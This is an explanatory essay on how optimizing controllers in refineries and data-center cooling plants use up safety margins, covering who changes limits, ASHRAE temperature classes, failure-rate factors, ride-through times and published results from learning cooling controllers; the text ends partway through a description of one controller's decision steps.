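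APC could also contribute to such accidents indirectly. McCormick warns that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move a valve or a setpoint once MPC does it for them. They still need that skill during startups and upsets, when the controller is often off. But if the controller prevents upsets, they would need it less often. Nobody has published data on which effect is larger.

A simple comparison of a refinery before and after an APC project would mislead, because the project changes more than the controller. Darby and colleagues explain that engineers first look for sticking valves, faulty instruments and badly placed sensors, which the plant has to fix before testing can begin. Those repairs could reduce accidents even if nobody ever turned the controller on. Comparing companies has a similar problem, because a company that keeps its controllers working probably also trains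 its operators and maintains its equipment well. Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of MPC at the Saudi Aramco facilities that trained their operators in it and had good communication between operators and engineers.

Alarm counts, though easy to collect, are hard to interpret. Emerson (2026), which sells alarm-management software, reports that a Romanian refinery used it to cut alarms by more than 95%. If a refinery did that in the same year as an APC project, the total would not show the new controller's effect. A plant that runs closer to its limits may also set off more alarms, and its staff might respond by changing the alarm thresholds.

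Comparing hours with a controller on to hours with it off is even worse, because operators tend to switch it off when the plant is in trouble. Suppose upsets fill 2% of the year, and a unit crosses a limit 10 times per 100 hours during upsets and 0.1 times per 100 hours otherwise. Suppose also that the controller has no effect on either rate, but is off during every upset and for another 8% of the year. The unit would then cross a limit 0.1 times per 100 hours with the controller on and about 2.1 times with it off, so the plant would look about 20 times safer with the controller on.

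Serious accidents are also too rare for a small study to show whether APC affects their rate. If a refinery has a major release once in 50 years on average, and running closer to the limits doubles that rate, researchers would need roughly 1,200 refinery-years with APC and 1,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. APC is now so common that finding comparable refineries without it would be difficult. Insurers' loss records also contain too few events, since they consist of rare, large losses.

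Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller events. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, a standard for process safety indicators, has a tier for events that stop short of a serious release, such as excursions beyond safe operating limits and demands on safety systems. A company with many similar units could install controllers on them in random order and compare the units that already have one with those that don't yet. It would have to repair valves and sensors on all the units first, and keep the same limits and alarm thresholds throughout the trial. It would also have to count every hour after installation, including those when operators had switched the controller off. Otherwise the study would leave out the time when a plant has the smaller margin and no controller keeping it within its limits.

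## Who moves the limits, and under what pressure?

An optimizer runs a plant up to the limits people have entered. It treats a limit that protects a vessel wall the same as one an operator typed in during last night's shift. The plant's margin therefore depends on who can change these limits. Several groups usually can, some with far less review than others.

### From the operator's screen to the automatic trip

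| Limit | Who usually changes it | Review before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Range in the optimizing controller | The operator on shift | Often none beyond a software check |
| Engineering limit, which bounds the operator's range | Control engineers | Whatever the site's own rules require |
| Integrity operating window, which protects equipment from corrosion and similar damage | Operations, process, inspection and materials staff together | A joint review, with a formal record of important changes |
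| Alarm setting | Engineers and operations staff, though at some plants it varies by operator | Rationalization, where the plant follows the alarm standard |
| Automatic trip | Whoever the site's change procedure authorizes | A formal review of the technical basis and the effect on safety |

According to Boder, operators at most plants may adjust the limits on the flows that a controller manipulates and on the quantities it watches. They may also take noncritical variables out of the controller. A few sites lock most of these settings. Boder sees a benefit in locking them, because an operator who dislikes the controller then has to switch it off instead of quietly narrowing its ranges, and engineers have to deal with the complaint. But locking also leaves good operators less room for judgment.

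*A Systematic Approach to Model Predictive Controller Constraint Handling* (Campher, 2011) found that Honeywell's widely used controller checks an operator's new limit only against the engineering limits. It doesn't use its own process model to test whether the plant can satisfy all the limits at once. An operator could set a minimum column temperature of 120 °C and a maximum steam flow that can heat the column only to 115 °C, and the software would accept both.

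Integrity operating windows come from Recommended Practice 584 of the American Petroleum Institute (API). Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) describes the practice's three categories of limit. Beyond a critical limit, equipment deteriorates within hours or days. Beyond a standard limit, extra damage builds up over weeks or months. Informational limits cover slower, long-term effects.

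People in the field disagree about what staying inside a window guarantees. Chemical Engineering's *Implementing integrity operating window program* describes the windows as the variation a plant can accept before equipment damage begins. Inspectioneering makes a weaker claim, that damage inside the window should be predictable but not necessarily slow. If the weaker claim is right, an optimizer that holds a unit at the edge of its window for years may be using up equipment life at a rate somebody has already accepted.

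Jerold Danis, a metallurgical engineer, describes in *Chemical Engineering Progress* (CEP, 2020) how a refinery should manage its operating windows. Each unit should have a steward, such as the chief operator or the process engineer, and everyone with a stake in the windows should meet at least quarterly. Even a decision to take fewer laboratory samples should involve all of them and go through management of change, the formal procedure for reviewing and recording changes. However, Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, reports that plants often define their windows without setting up a full program to manage them, and that the programs they do set up tend to lapse. Hall works for an engineering firm in this field, so he has some interest in finding programs that need help.

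US plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals must also follow a federal rule, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them. Before employers change the technology, equipment or procedures, they must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who has to authorize it. The rule lets each employer decide who authorizes a change.

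ISHN's *Managing process changes* explains that a plant needs a formal review when it moves operating parameters outside the documented ranges, but a change inside those ranges may not need one. Suppose the documented maximum for a vessel is 730 °C, the engineering limit is 720 °C and the operators' upper limit is 700 °C. Staff can raise the operators' limit to 720 °C without changing a documented safety limit. A cautious crew might rarely run the vessel above 700 °C, but an optimizer whose objective improves with temperature will run it at 720 °C, which cuts the margin below the documented maximum from 30 °C to 10 °C.

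Changing an alarm setting can also reduce protection. Emerson's *Operational Limits*, a vendor white paper, uses "safety margin" for the band between the alarm and the trip, where an operator can still correct a problem. If the vessel's alarm sounds at 700 °C, its trip acts at 730 °C and the temperature rises by 3 °C a minute, the operator has ten minutes. Raising the alarm to 715 °C, perhaps because the optimizer now sets it off every day, leaves five minutes. Emerson recommends tracking how often and how long a plant runs inside this band, which would reveal the loss even if nobody recorded why the alarm was moved.

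### The shift tightens, the plan loosens

Operators mostly change limits in the cautious direction. Some narrow a controller's ranges because they distrust it, as on the cracking unit that Boder visited. Others have a specific reason, such as steadying part of the process during a disturbance. They should restore the old limit afterward, but they don't always do so. ISHN reports that, according to the US workplace safety regulator, plants commonly fail to document time limits for temporary changes.

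Pressure in the other direction tends to come from people who work further from the control panel. Hwang and Mukund (2022), in *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence*, describe a refinery whose catalytic cracker processes 90,000 to 105,000 barrels a day. Every week its planning and economics team ran a linear program and decided whether to favor a higher feed rate or more complete conversion of the feed. It usually chose the higher rate. The team then set a feed target, and operations staff would "slowly change the upper limit" in the controller until the unit reached the target (PTQ, 2022).

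The unit was fouling unusually fast at the same time. Its controller raised the feed to the new upper limit, while engineers and operators adjusted the permitted reactor temperatures by hand to keep slide valves and a gas compressor within their limits. The planners' linear program didn't represent those limits in as much detail as the controller did, so the planners who set the target knew less about how much more the unit could handle than the staff who had to meet it.

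Hwang and Mukund report that the feed limit, a production limit, was raised. They don't report that anyone relaxed the limits on regenerator temperature or on the pressure drop across the slide valves. Raising the feed limit moved the unit closer to those limits and used up slack. This would have eroded the unit's protection against damage only as far as the plant had been relying on that slack.

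Hwang and Mukund both work for Imubit, which sells a neural-network controller as the replacement for this weekly routine, so they have a reason to make the old method look clumsy. They credit their product with an extra $0.53 per barrel, which would be about $48,000 a day at 90,000 barrels. They also say it respected the unit's limits effectively, but they present this as a reason for operators to trust it and give no measurements of how close to those limits the unit ran. Their account of the feed limit being slowly raised is more believable than the sales claims, because they mention it in passing as ordinary practice and aren't criticizing it.

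Corrosion specialists describe something similar. Inspectioneering (2017) lists "operational rate creep" among changes that can seriously affect how equipment degrades, and says plants have made such changes without a thorough review, often because they didn't understand the impact. Danis writes that many refinery units run at higher throughputs than their designers intended. Small increases are easy to miss. If a crew raises a feed limit by 0.2% a week, the limit is 11% higher after a year, but a procedure that requires review only for single changes above 2% would never apply.

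### Ranking the limits by what they cost

A large controller has dozens of limits, so staff may not notice which ones are reducing profit. Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, built a tool to identify those limits. They tested it on the main distillation column of a catalytic cracker, where a Honeywell controller handles 47 variables. Twenty-nine of these have both a high and a low limit, making 58 limits.

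The tool uses two values for each limit, an "ideal" value from the controller's technical documentation and a "real" value that the operators have currently entered. Vargan and colleagues copied the steady-state part of the controller's optimization and solved it with the real values. The solution gives a Lagrange multiplier, the shadow price described earlier, for every limit. Sorting the limits by multiplier puts those with the largest saving per unit of loosening first.

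As a check, they put one limit at a time back to its documented value, solved the problem again and divided the change in cost by the change in the limit:

$$\tilde\lambda_i = \frac{J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{ideal},i}}{RC_i - IC_i}.$$

Here $J$ is the lowest cost the optimizer can reach, $RC_i$ is the operators' value for limit $i$, and $IC_i$ is the documented value. This slower method ranked the limits in the same order as the multipliers every time over 48 hours of plant data. The full multiplier calculation takes about six seconds, and the refinery now uses the procedure.

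At the hour that the paper describes in detail, eight of the 58 limits were binding. Vargan and colleagues set one aside because the column was already violating it. Four of the other seven stood at their documented values, so the tool's advice was to keep them. Operators had changed the remaining three:

| Limit | Operators' value | Documented value | Cost per unit (second method) | Cost of the whole change |
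|---|---|---|---|---|
| High limit on variable 20 | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | About 10,000 |
| High limit on variable 8 | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | About 100,000 |
| High limit on variable 1 | 191.5 | 195 | 93.2 | About 330 |

The table's last column multiplies the cost per unit by the size of the change and is not part of the paper's ranking. Variables 20 and 8 tie on cost per unit, but restoring the limit on variable 8 would recover ten times as much because operators had moved it ten times as far. The costs are in the model's own units, so reading them as money would be unwise. Two unrelated limits have exactly the same multiplier, which may reflect the penalty weights that the tool's designers chose more than the economics of the process.

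All three changes had tightened a limit, which fits Boder's experience. Operators put the limit on variable 20 back after 12 hours, while the other two needed a closer look. Vargan and colleagues say that operators sometimes relax limits too, but they don't say how often. Two days on one column can't show whether tightening or relaxing is more common across the industry.

The tool is much better at finding excessive caution than excessive risk. If operators relax a limit so far that it no longer binds, its multiplier is zero and it drops off the list. If they relax it and the column operates at the new limit, the tool would recommend restoring the documented one, but the calculated "loss" would be negative because the plant is making more money. The paper plots losses on a logarithmic scale, which can't show negative numbers.

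### What the ranking leaves out

The three largest multipliers at that hour, between 810,000 and 24 million, all belonged to limits that the tool advised keeping. That advice came from the documentation. The calculation showed that loosening these limits would bring the largest gains, but it did not estimate how doing so might affect the column.

Any ranking of this kind is flawed when the objective omits the harm that a limit prevents. Suppose loosening a temperature limit by one degree earns $5,000 a day, or $1.8 million a year. It also raises the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 0.5% to 1%, which adds $2.5 million a year in expected losses. The company would be $0.7 million a year worse off, but the ranking includes only the gain, so this limit could appear above one that is safe to loosen and would earn $3,000 a day. A manager with time to challenge only one limit would probably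 choose the temperature limit.

Vargan and colleagues reduce this danger by never recommending a value looser than the documented one. The protection depends on the accuracy of the documents, which may predate a change of feed or years of fouling. It is still a meaningful restraint that the hydrotreater software described earlier lacked.

A safety reviewer could instead use the same list to decide which limits' histories most need an audit. Those are the limits with the highest multipliers, because planners and engineers have the most to gain from loosening them. The list would also need to include the reason for each limit, its owner and the date someone last tested it, since shadow prices don't provide this information.

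### Accidents without an optimizer

In two of the refinery accidents described earlier, people departed from a limit or a rule with no optimizer involved. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that in earlier startups at Texas City, crews had routinely filled the column past the level specified in the startup procedure, because too little liquid could interrupt the flow through a furnace and damage it. This is close to what Cook and Rasmussen call flirting with the margin, although the crews were trying to protect equipment and keep the startup on track more than to increase output.

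In 2015, staff at the Torrance refinery wanted to repair equipment while the cracker was on standby. They reused a 2012 written exception to the normal procedure without enough analysis to confirm that the conditions it relied on still held. Someone had reviewed the exception, but it described the unit as it was in 2012. The refinery also had no safe operating limits for that standby state.

The CSB's main findings don't point to an optimizer in either case. The longer greasing intervals before the Alaska Airlines crash are a clearer example of people revising a limit to save work, also without an optimizer. These cases show that limits can weaken under ordinary human pressure, but not whether an optimizer makes that more likely. An optimizer might make it more likely by showing what each limit costs each day, or less likely by taking routine decisions away from tired crews.

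### When the old limit was too cautious

Engineers who relax limits often argue that the old ones were needlessly tight, and sometimes they are right. Buenemann, in *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, describes a refinery that ran a diesel unit with a wide buffer on flash point, the temperature at which the fuel's vapor can ignite. She calls this "giving up margin", meaning profit margin. She works for Imubit, but her basic argument is sound. A laboratory can test the flash point of every batch, so a refinery can narrow the buffer, check the results and widen it again before bad diesel leaves the site.

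Limits that protect equipment are harder to test this way because the damage may appear long after the change. A week of operation could reveal a problem above a critical limit, where equipment deteriorates within days, but would reveal almost nothing above a standard limit. If hotter operation doubles a pipe's corrosion rate from 0.2 to 0.4 mm a year, the extra loss after 12 months is 0.2 mm, which an inspection accurate to 0.3 mm could miss. Yet a pipe with 4 mm to spare would last 10 years instead of 20.

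Past success is also ambiguous. Danis warns that after a shutdown inspection finds no damage, staff may want to eliminate some integrity windows. But a clean inspection may mean either that the window was unnecessary or that it worked. Many refinery units have also outlived their design lives while running above their design throughput. Their survival suggests that the original designers were cautious, but it doesn't show how much safety margin remains.

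Engineers who claim that a limit was needlessly cautious need evidence about where harm begins, such as a corrosion study, a test to failure or a better calculation of the stress in a vessel wall. If they have it, relaxing the limit may reduce the nominal margin but remove little real protection. Relaxing a limit without such evidence changes the plant's margin by an unknown amount.

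## How warm can a data center run, and what margin does it give up?

The data-center industry has publicly relaxed its limit on the temperature of air entering servers. ASHRAE publishes both the limit and estimates of how failure rates change with temperature. Those estimates can help assess how much protection is lost by running a room warmer.

### Two ranges and five classes

Before 2004, each manufacturer published its own temperature specification, and a typical data center ran at 20 to 21 °C because people assumed that colder was better. As ASHRAE's *2011 Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* (2011) recounts, a room with equipment from several makers usually followed the strictest specification, plus a safety factor. ASHRAE replaced this practice with common ranges for the air entering the equipment. Engineers from the manufacturers negotiated the ranges and shared some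 of their failure data, so those who changed the limit had evidence about where harm begins.

In the recommended range, equipment runs most reliably while the building still uses energy reasonably efficiently. The allowable range is wider. The US government's *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) notes that manufacturers test equipment across the allowable range for functionality, not reliability.

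In 2008, ASHRAE raised the top of the recommended range from 25 to 27 °C and kept it there through the fifth edition in 2021. The 2011 edition added two equipment classes, A3 and A4, that tolerate hotter air.

| Class | Typical equipment | Top of recommended range (°C) | Allowable range (°C) | Room between the two upper limits (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Enterprise servers in tightly controlled rooms | 27 | 15–32 | 5 |
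| A2 | Mass-market servers in rooms with some control | 27 | 10–35 | 8 |
| A3 | As A2, built for hotter air | 27 | 5–40 | 13 |
| A4 | As A3, built for still hotter air | 27 | 5–45 | 18 |
| H1 | High-density servers | 22 | Up to 25 | 3 |

Class H1, introduced in 2021, has lower limits. Upsite's *Major Changes to ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines, Part 2*, a vendor's article, explains that these servers have higher power density but their chips have similar maximum temperatures, so the incoming air has to be cooler. If an operator replaces A2 servers with H1 servers and leaves the room at 26 °C, the new servers will be above their allowable limit.

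Altitude lowers the limits too, because thin air carries away less heat. At 1,600 m, ASHRAE's corrections reduce the upper limit from 35 to about 33 °C for class A2 and from 45 to about 40 °C for class A4.

### The buffer above 27 °C

Some operators treated the recommended range as mandatory, which ASHRAE says it never intended. ASHRAE accepts short periods outside the range, for example to use cool outside air for more of the year. According to a paper from IBM, the allowable ranges are only for short-term operation or a cooling malfunction.

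If staff set an energy-minimizing controller's limit to 32 °C because class A1 allows it, the controller will hold the room there for as long as warmer air saves energy. The room will then routinely run at temperatures that IBM reserves for emergencies.

ASHRAE warns that manufacturers design equipment with "little to no margin" at the very top of the allowable range. The recommended range used to provide a buffer below that point, but ASHRAE acknowledged in its 2011 edition that operators who choose their own range may remove it. In the same edition, it stopped promising "full performance operation" across the allowable range and promised only "full operation". Near the top, a processor may slow itself down to stay cool. Many other components have no temperature sensor or way to reduce their power, and can lose data if they overheat.

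Manufacturers also rely on extreme workloads rarely occurring when the room is hot. Suppose a server runs extreme workloads 2% of the year and the room is hot 1% of the year, and the two are independent. They would be expected to overlap for less than two hours a year. If a controller keeps the room hot all year, all 175 hours of extreme workloads occur in a hot room.

Van Geet and Sickinger advise operators to stay within the recommended range. They suggest a setpoint of 77 to 79 °F (25 to 26 °C), which leaves a margin of 1 to 3 °F below a target maximum of 80 °F at the warmest inlet. They would raise the temperature in small steps, and only after separating the cold air entering the racks from the hot air leaving them. Without this separation, some servers draw in exhaust from their neighbors and run much hotter than the average. Data Center Dynamics' *The common misconceptions of using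 the ASHRAE thermal guidelines* adds that operators who choose a different range should check the servers' warranty terms.

### When warmer air stops saving energy

Warmer air saves energy partly because it allows warmer chilled water, which reduces the work of the chiller's compressor. It also allows more hours of cooling with an economizer, a system that uses outside air or water cooled by outside air. An air-side economizer can save energy whenever the outside air is cooler than the air returning from the servers, if the humidity is acceptable. A warmer room raises the temperature of the returning air, so the outside air is cool enough more often and the compressors can run for less of the year.

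Servers use more power as their inlet air warms. Their fans speed up, and fan power rises with roughly the cube of speed. In Van Geet and Sickinger's example, a server's fans run 30% faster at 33 °C than at 25 °C, so they draw more than twice the power ($1.3^3 \approx 2.2$). Some chips also leak more current when they are hot. ASHRAE estimates that total server power rises by 4 to 8% between 15 and 30 °C, and by 7 to 20% between 15 and 35 °C.

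Whether a warmer setting saves energy for the whole building depends on how much the cooling plant uses to begin with. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. If a warmer setting raises server power by 5% and cuts everything else by 20%, the building saves energy only when its initial PUE is above 1.25.

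| | Computing (kW) | Everything else (kW) | Total (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average plant, cooler | 1,000 | 560 | 1,560 | 1.56 |
| Average plant, warmer | 1,050 | 448 | 1,498 | 1.43 |
| Efficient plant, cooler | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1.20 |
| Efficient plant, warmer | 1,050 | 160 | 1,210 | 1.15 |

The average plant saves 62 kW, while the efficient plant uses 10 kW more. This may explain why two sources seem to disagree. Van Geet and Sickinger say that cooling savings are much larger than the extra fan power in most cases, whereas ASHRAE says the hottest allowable setting isn't guaranteed to use the least energy. ASHRAE adds that server fans typically used the least energy at the top of the recommended range.

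PUE improves with warming in both plants because server fans count as computing power. A controller that minimizes PUE would therefore warm the efficient plant and waste energy. A controller that minimizes total power might stop at a cooler setting before reaching any limit, like the controller with the wear term in the earlier example.

Faster fans are also louder, and few energy objectives account for the effect on technicians' hearing. ASHRAE predicts that a typical rack of high-end servers makes 4.7 decibels more noise at 30 °C than at 25 °C. That increase would take an aisle from 85 decibels, the level at which employers must run a hearing-conservation program, to 89.7. This is above the European threshold of 87 for further measures such as mandatory hearing protection and just below the American threshold of 90.

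### How many more servers fail

ASHRAE's x-factor is the failure rate of a server running continuously at a given inlet temperature, relative to its failure rate at 20 °C.

| Inlet temperature (°C) | Lower bound | Average factor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| 27.5 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.63 |
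| 35 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.74 |

If 300 of 10,000 servers fail in a year at 20 °C, about 402 would fail at 27.5 °C, with bounds of 336 and 462. For most operators, the extra hundred or so failures are a maintenance cost rather than a danger, and they can weigh that cost against the electricity bill.

When the temperature varies, ASHRAE weights each factor by the share of hours spent near that temperature. In a Chicago data center cooled by outside air, with a minimum of 15 to 20 °C in winter, the calculation is

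$$0.676(0.865) + 0.172(1.13) + 0.106(1.335) + 0.046(1.482) = 0.99.$$

The four terms cover 15–20, 20–25, 25–30 and 30–35 °C. The cool months offset the effect of summer days above 30 °C on the yearly average. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines* (2015) includes a version of this example and describes the result as almost exactly the same as tight control at 68 °F (20 °C).

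The result holds only if the room is allowed to get cool. If a controller in the same building recirculates exhaust air to keep the inlets between 25 and 30 °C whenever the weather permits, the first three terms become $0.954(1.335)$. The yearly factor then rises from 0.99 to 1.34, or 36% more failures, even though the hottest day of the year is no hotter than before. An operator therefore can't use the Chicago figure to justify a constant 27 °C and would need to recalculate the factor from the same table for that schedule.

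Outside-air cooling in Singapore gives the same factor of 1.34, because the air never falls below 20 °C. The tropics are also humid, and ASHRAE advises operators of critical sites to keep relative humidity below 60%, since damp air speeds up corrosion and can turn dust on circuit boards into a path for stray current. In humid, polluted places, it says operators may need to dry and filter the air, which uses some of the energy that outside air saves. The 2021 guidelines permit up to 70% where pollution is low, but only 50% where tests show too much corrosion, so a controller needs a corrosion reading to apply the right limit. A standard that Singapore's government launched in 2023 encourages operators to raise temperatures gradually to 26 °C or above; 26 °C is still inside ASHRAE's recommended range.

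There is less evidence from working data centers than the table suggests. ASHRAE cites two sites at about 20 °C where 2.5 to 3.8% of blade servers needed hardware attention within a year. The share was 4.5% at a similar site where outside-air cooling occasionally let the temperature reach 35 °C. Nobody sorted the failures by cause, and outside air also brings in moisture and dust, so the difference can't be attributed to heat.

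Two older studies also suggest that a moderate increase in temperature does little harm to equipment of that time, provided the cooling keeps working. In *Temperature Management in Data Centers*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2012) analyzed field records from several large operators. Disk errors increased with temperature more slowly than the standard models predicted, and memory errors showed no clear link to temperature. Manousakis and colleagues (2016) compared nine very large data centers in *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* and concluded that relative humidity mattered more than temperature. High humidity damaged the disks' controllers and connectors in particular. Both studies, like ASHRAE's factors, describe hardware from before today's dense AI racks.

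### Minutes without cooling

Ride-through time is how long equipment stays within its temperature limit after cooling is lost. A simple heat balance gives an estimate:

$$t = \frac{C\,(T_{\max} - T_0)}{P}.$$

$P$ is the heat the servers produce, $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $T_{\max}$ is the limit, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the room and its contents by one degree.

In a hall with 1 MW of servers and 2,000 cubic meters of air, the air alone absorbs about 2.4 MJ per degree. Without cooling, it would warm by 25 °C a minute and go from 27 to 32 °C in 12 seconds. Racks, servers and walls absorb heat too, though only as fast as the air can pass it to them. If they bring the total heat capacity $C$ to 50 MJ per degree, the hall warms by 1.2 °C a minute.

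| Starting temperature and limit (°C) | Class | Time at 1 MW (minutes) | Time at 2 MW (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 32 | A1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 27 to 32 | A1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 27 to 35 | A2 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 27 to 40 | A3 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| 22 to 25 | H1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

If the chillers need five minutes to restart after a power cut, the A1 hall at 1 MW gets through with time to spare if it started at 20 °C, but not if it started at 27 °C. Buying A3 servers would more than restore the lost time. In 2011, ASHRAE put the extra cost at 1 to 2% per server, if better cooling is enough to reach the higher class. Doubling the power in the same hall halves every ride-through time, so denser racks can take away more time than a warmer setpoint. These estimates assume an evenly mixed room, but real halls have hot spots that reach the limit first, and server fans add heat when they speed up during the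 emergency.

A tank of chilled water gives operators more time if backup power keeps the pumps and fans running. Twenty cubic meters of water warming from 10 to 20 °C can absorb 1 MW of heat for 14 minutes. If the operator has raised the water's normal temperature to 15 °C to save energy, the same tank lasts 7 minutes, and this loss adds to the time lost by starting with warmer air.

Outside air can fully replace the compressors during a failure. Van Geet and Sickinger count this as a reliability benefit of economizers in mild climates, as long as the outside air is cooler than the equipment's maximum temperature, typically 90 to 95 °F (32 to 35 °C). This backup is least available in a heat wave, when the chillers are also under the heaviest load.

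### What operators said about cooling outages

London reached 40 °C on 19 July 2022, and one of Google's data centers there lost cooling. Google attributed the outage to the simultaneous failure of several redundant cooling systems and also mentioned the extraordinary heat outside.

In August 2023, a dip in the utility's voltage knocked chillers offline in Microsoft's Australia East region, near Sydney. Microsoft said the night staff was too small to restart them in time. The water in the cooling loop then became too warm for the chillers to restart, so Microsoft had to shut down servers until the water cooled. In November 2025, the futures exchange CME halted trading after a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago. CyrusOne, which runs the building, reported a chiller plant failure that affected several cooling units.

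A raised setpoint isn't among these explanations, but the starting temperature would still have affected how long staff had to respond. The Sydney outage also showed that a chiller won't restart if its water is too warm, a limit that the server-air ranges don't include. Water that normally runs warmer reaches that limit sooner, so an engineer who raises the chilled-water setpoint needs to know what the limit is.

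### Cooling with warm water

Water's heat capacity is orders of magnitude higher than air's, according to Coles, Ellsworth and Martinez in *“Hot” for Warm Water Cooling*. Cold plates, which carry water directly over the chips, can therefore cool them with quite warm water, and an outdoor tower can often cool that water without a compressor. According to FMLink's *ASHRAE’s updated guidance on cooling data centers adds supply water temperature classification*, ASHRAE's classes for liquid cooling go up to water above 45 °C, which is warm enough to heat buildings.

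A chip's thermal margin depends on both the temperature of its cooling water and how much hotter than the water it runs, so warm water alone does not imply a thin margin. Suppose a chip must stay below 85 °C and runs 30 °C hotter than its water. Water at 45 °C leaves 10 °C of margin, and water at 25 °C leaves 30 °C. If a new workload raises the chip's power by a third, the chip runs 40 °C hotter than the water, and the 45 °C supply leaves no margin.

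The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shows how much spare cooling a plant may keep. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) modeled Frontier's cooling from a year of records and calculated that the pumps moved 2.9 times the minimum thermally safe flow of water. Operators had set the pumps to one fixed speed for winter and a higher one for summer. In simulation, adjusting the flow alone saved 20.4% of the energy. Adjusting the supply temperature as well raised the saving to 30.1%, or 27.8% with realistic limits on how fast the equipment can change.

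For the same heat, cutting the flow to the minimum multiplies the water's temperature rise by 2.9 and brings the water to its temperature limit. If pump power follows the cube of flow, as the model assumes, halving the flow saves 87.5% of the pumping energy and leaves the flow at 1.45 times the minimum. Cutting it the rest of the way saves only another 8 percentage points, but an optimizer with a hard limit and no back-off would still do it.

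The estimated waste also depends on what counts as normal. In a second analysis from the same year, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) compared Frontier's energy use with the amount predicted from its own usual operation. They found about 85 MWh of excess, which is under 2% of the roughly 5,300 MWh that cooling and other overhead use in a year at the plant's average load and PUE of 1.05. They considered only small changes, with supply water at most 1.5 °C warmer and no loop below 90% of its recorded flow. These limits keep the plant near conditions it has already run under, whereas the larger savings come from running at the thermal limit. Neither analysis changed anything on the real machine, unlike the learning controllers in the next section.

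Liquid cooling also leaves less time to respond if a pump stops. A 100 kW rack that holds 50 kg of water would warm it by 20 °C in about 42 seconds, and hot spots at the chips would leave even less time. If only the outdoor towers fail and the pumps keep running, all the water in the loop absorbs the heat. A loop with 5,000 kg of water per megawatt would then take about seven minutes to warm by 20 °C.

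## What have learning controllers done in working cooling plants?

Google first used machine learning to advise its data-center cooling operators, and later let the software control the cooling directly. Companies and researchers have since published results from several other working plants. Most of these results include detailed figures for energy savings but much less information about how close the plants came to their limits.

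### Google's move from advice to direct control

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the system but found that using it took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, responding to the pressure to reduce effort that Rasmussen called the workload gradient.

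By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling itself at several data centers. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met a set of safety limits. It made 288 of these decisions a day, too many for an operator to review each one.

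Google built in eight safety mechanisms, including these:

- The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence.
- It checked the chosen actions against limits that the operators had defined. The data center's local control system then checked them again against its own limits.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's existing rules would take over.

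Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings. This restriction is a back-off that people imposed from outside the optimizer. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, "for even greater reductions". Widening a range with experience is ordinary good practice, but it can be drift in Rasmussen's sense if nobody has tested where harm begins. Gasparik and colleagues don't explain what evidence Google would require.

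The improvement in energy used per ton of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the increase to more data, and the wider range was still only planned then. They measured the improvement against the plants' history before AI control. They published no temperatures and describe no correction for weather, which affects how much energy a plant needs per ton.

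### Doubts about the savings and the label

Google had made a larger claim in 2016, that the recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%. Jadhav and Liu recount that Lazic and colleagues criticized this claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. Lazic and colleagues used predictive control to cut cooling costs at Google's data centers by 17.9%, a figure that Jadhav and Liu call rigorously documented. The gap between the two figures doesn't show how wrong the 40% was, because that figure is for energy and the 17.9% is for cost.

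It is also unclear whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed case, because the public record could equally fit predictive control. The survey does count BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested at two commercial sites. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers. Whether the controller used RL or predictive control makes little difference to the safety margin, since either kind would search for the action that uses the least energy within its limits.

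### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER ran one chiller plant on a university campus and another in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as chilled-water temperatures and pump flows, to minimize energy use. It had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured quantities.

BCOOLER relied on predictions from ten neural networks to stay within the limits on 24 measured quantities. Each network estimated those quantities and the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same structure but different starting weights, and the team retrained them every day.

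Each decision had four steps:

1. The controller generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action limits.
2. The networks predicted the energy use and the limited quantities for each combination.
3. The controller discarded every combination that it predicted would violate a limit, after allowing for uncertainty.
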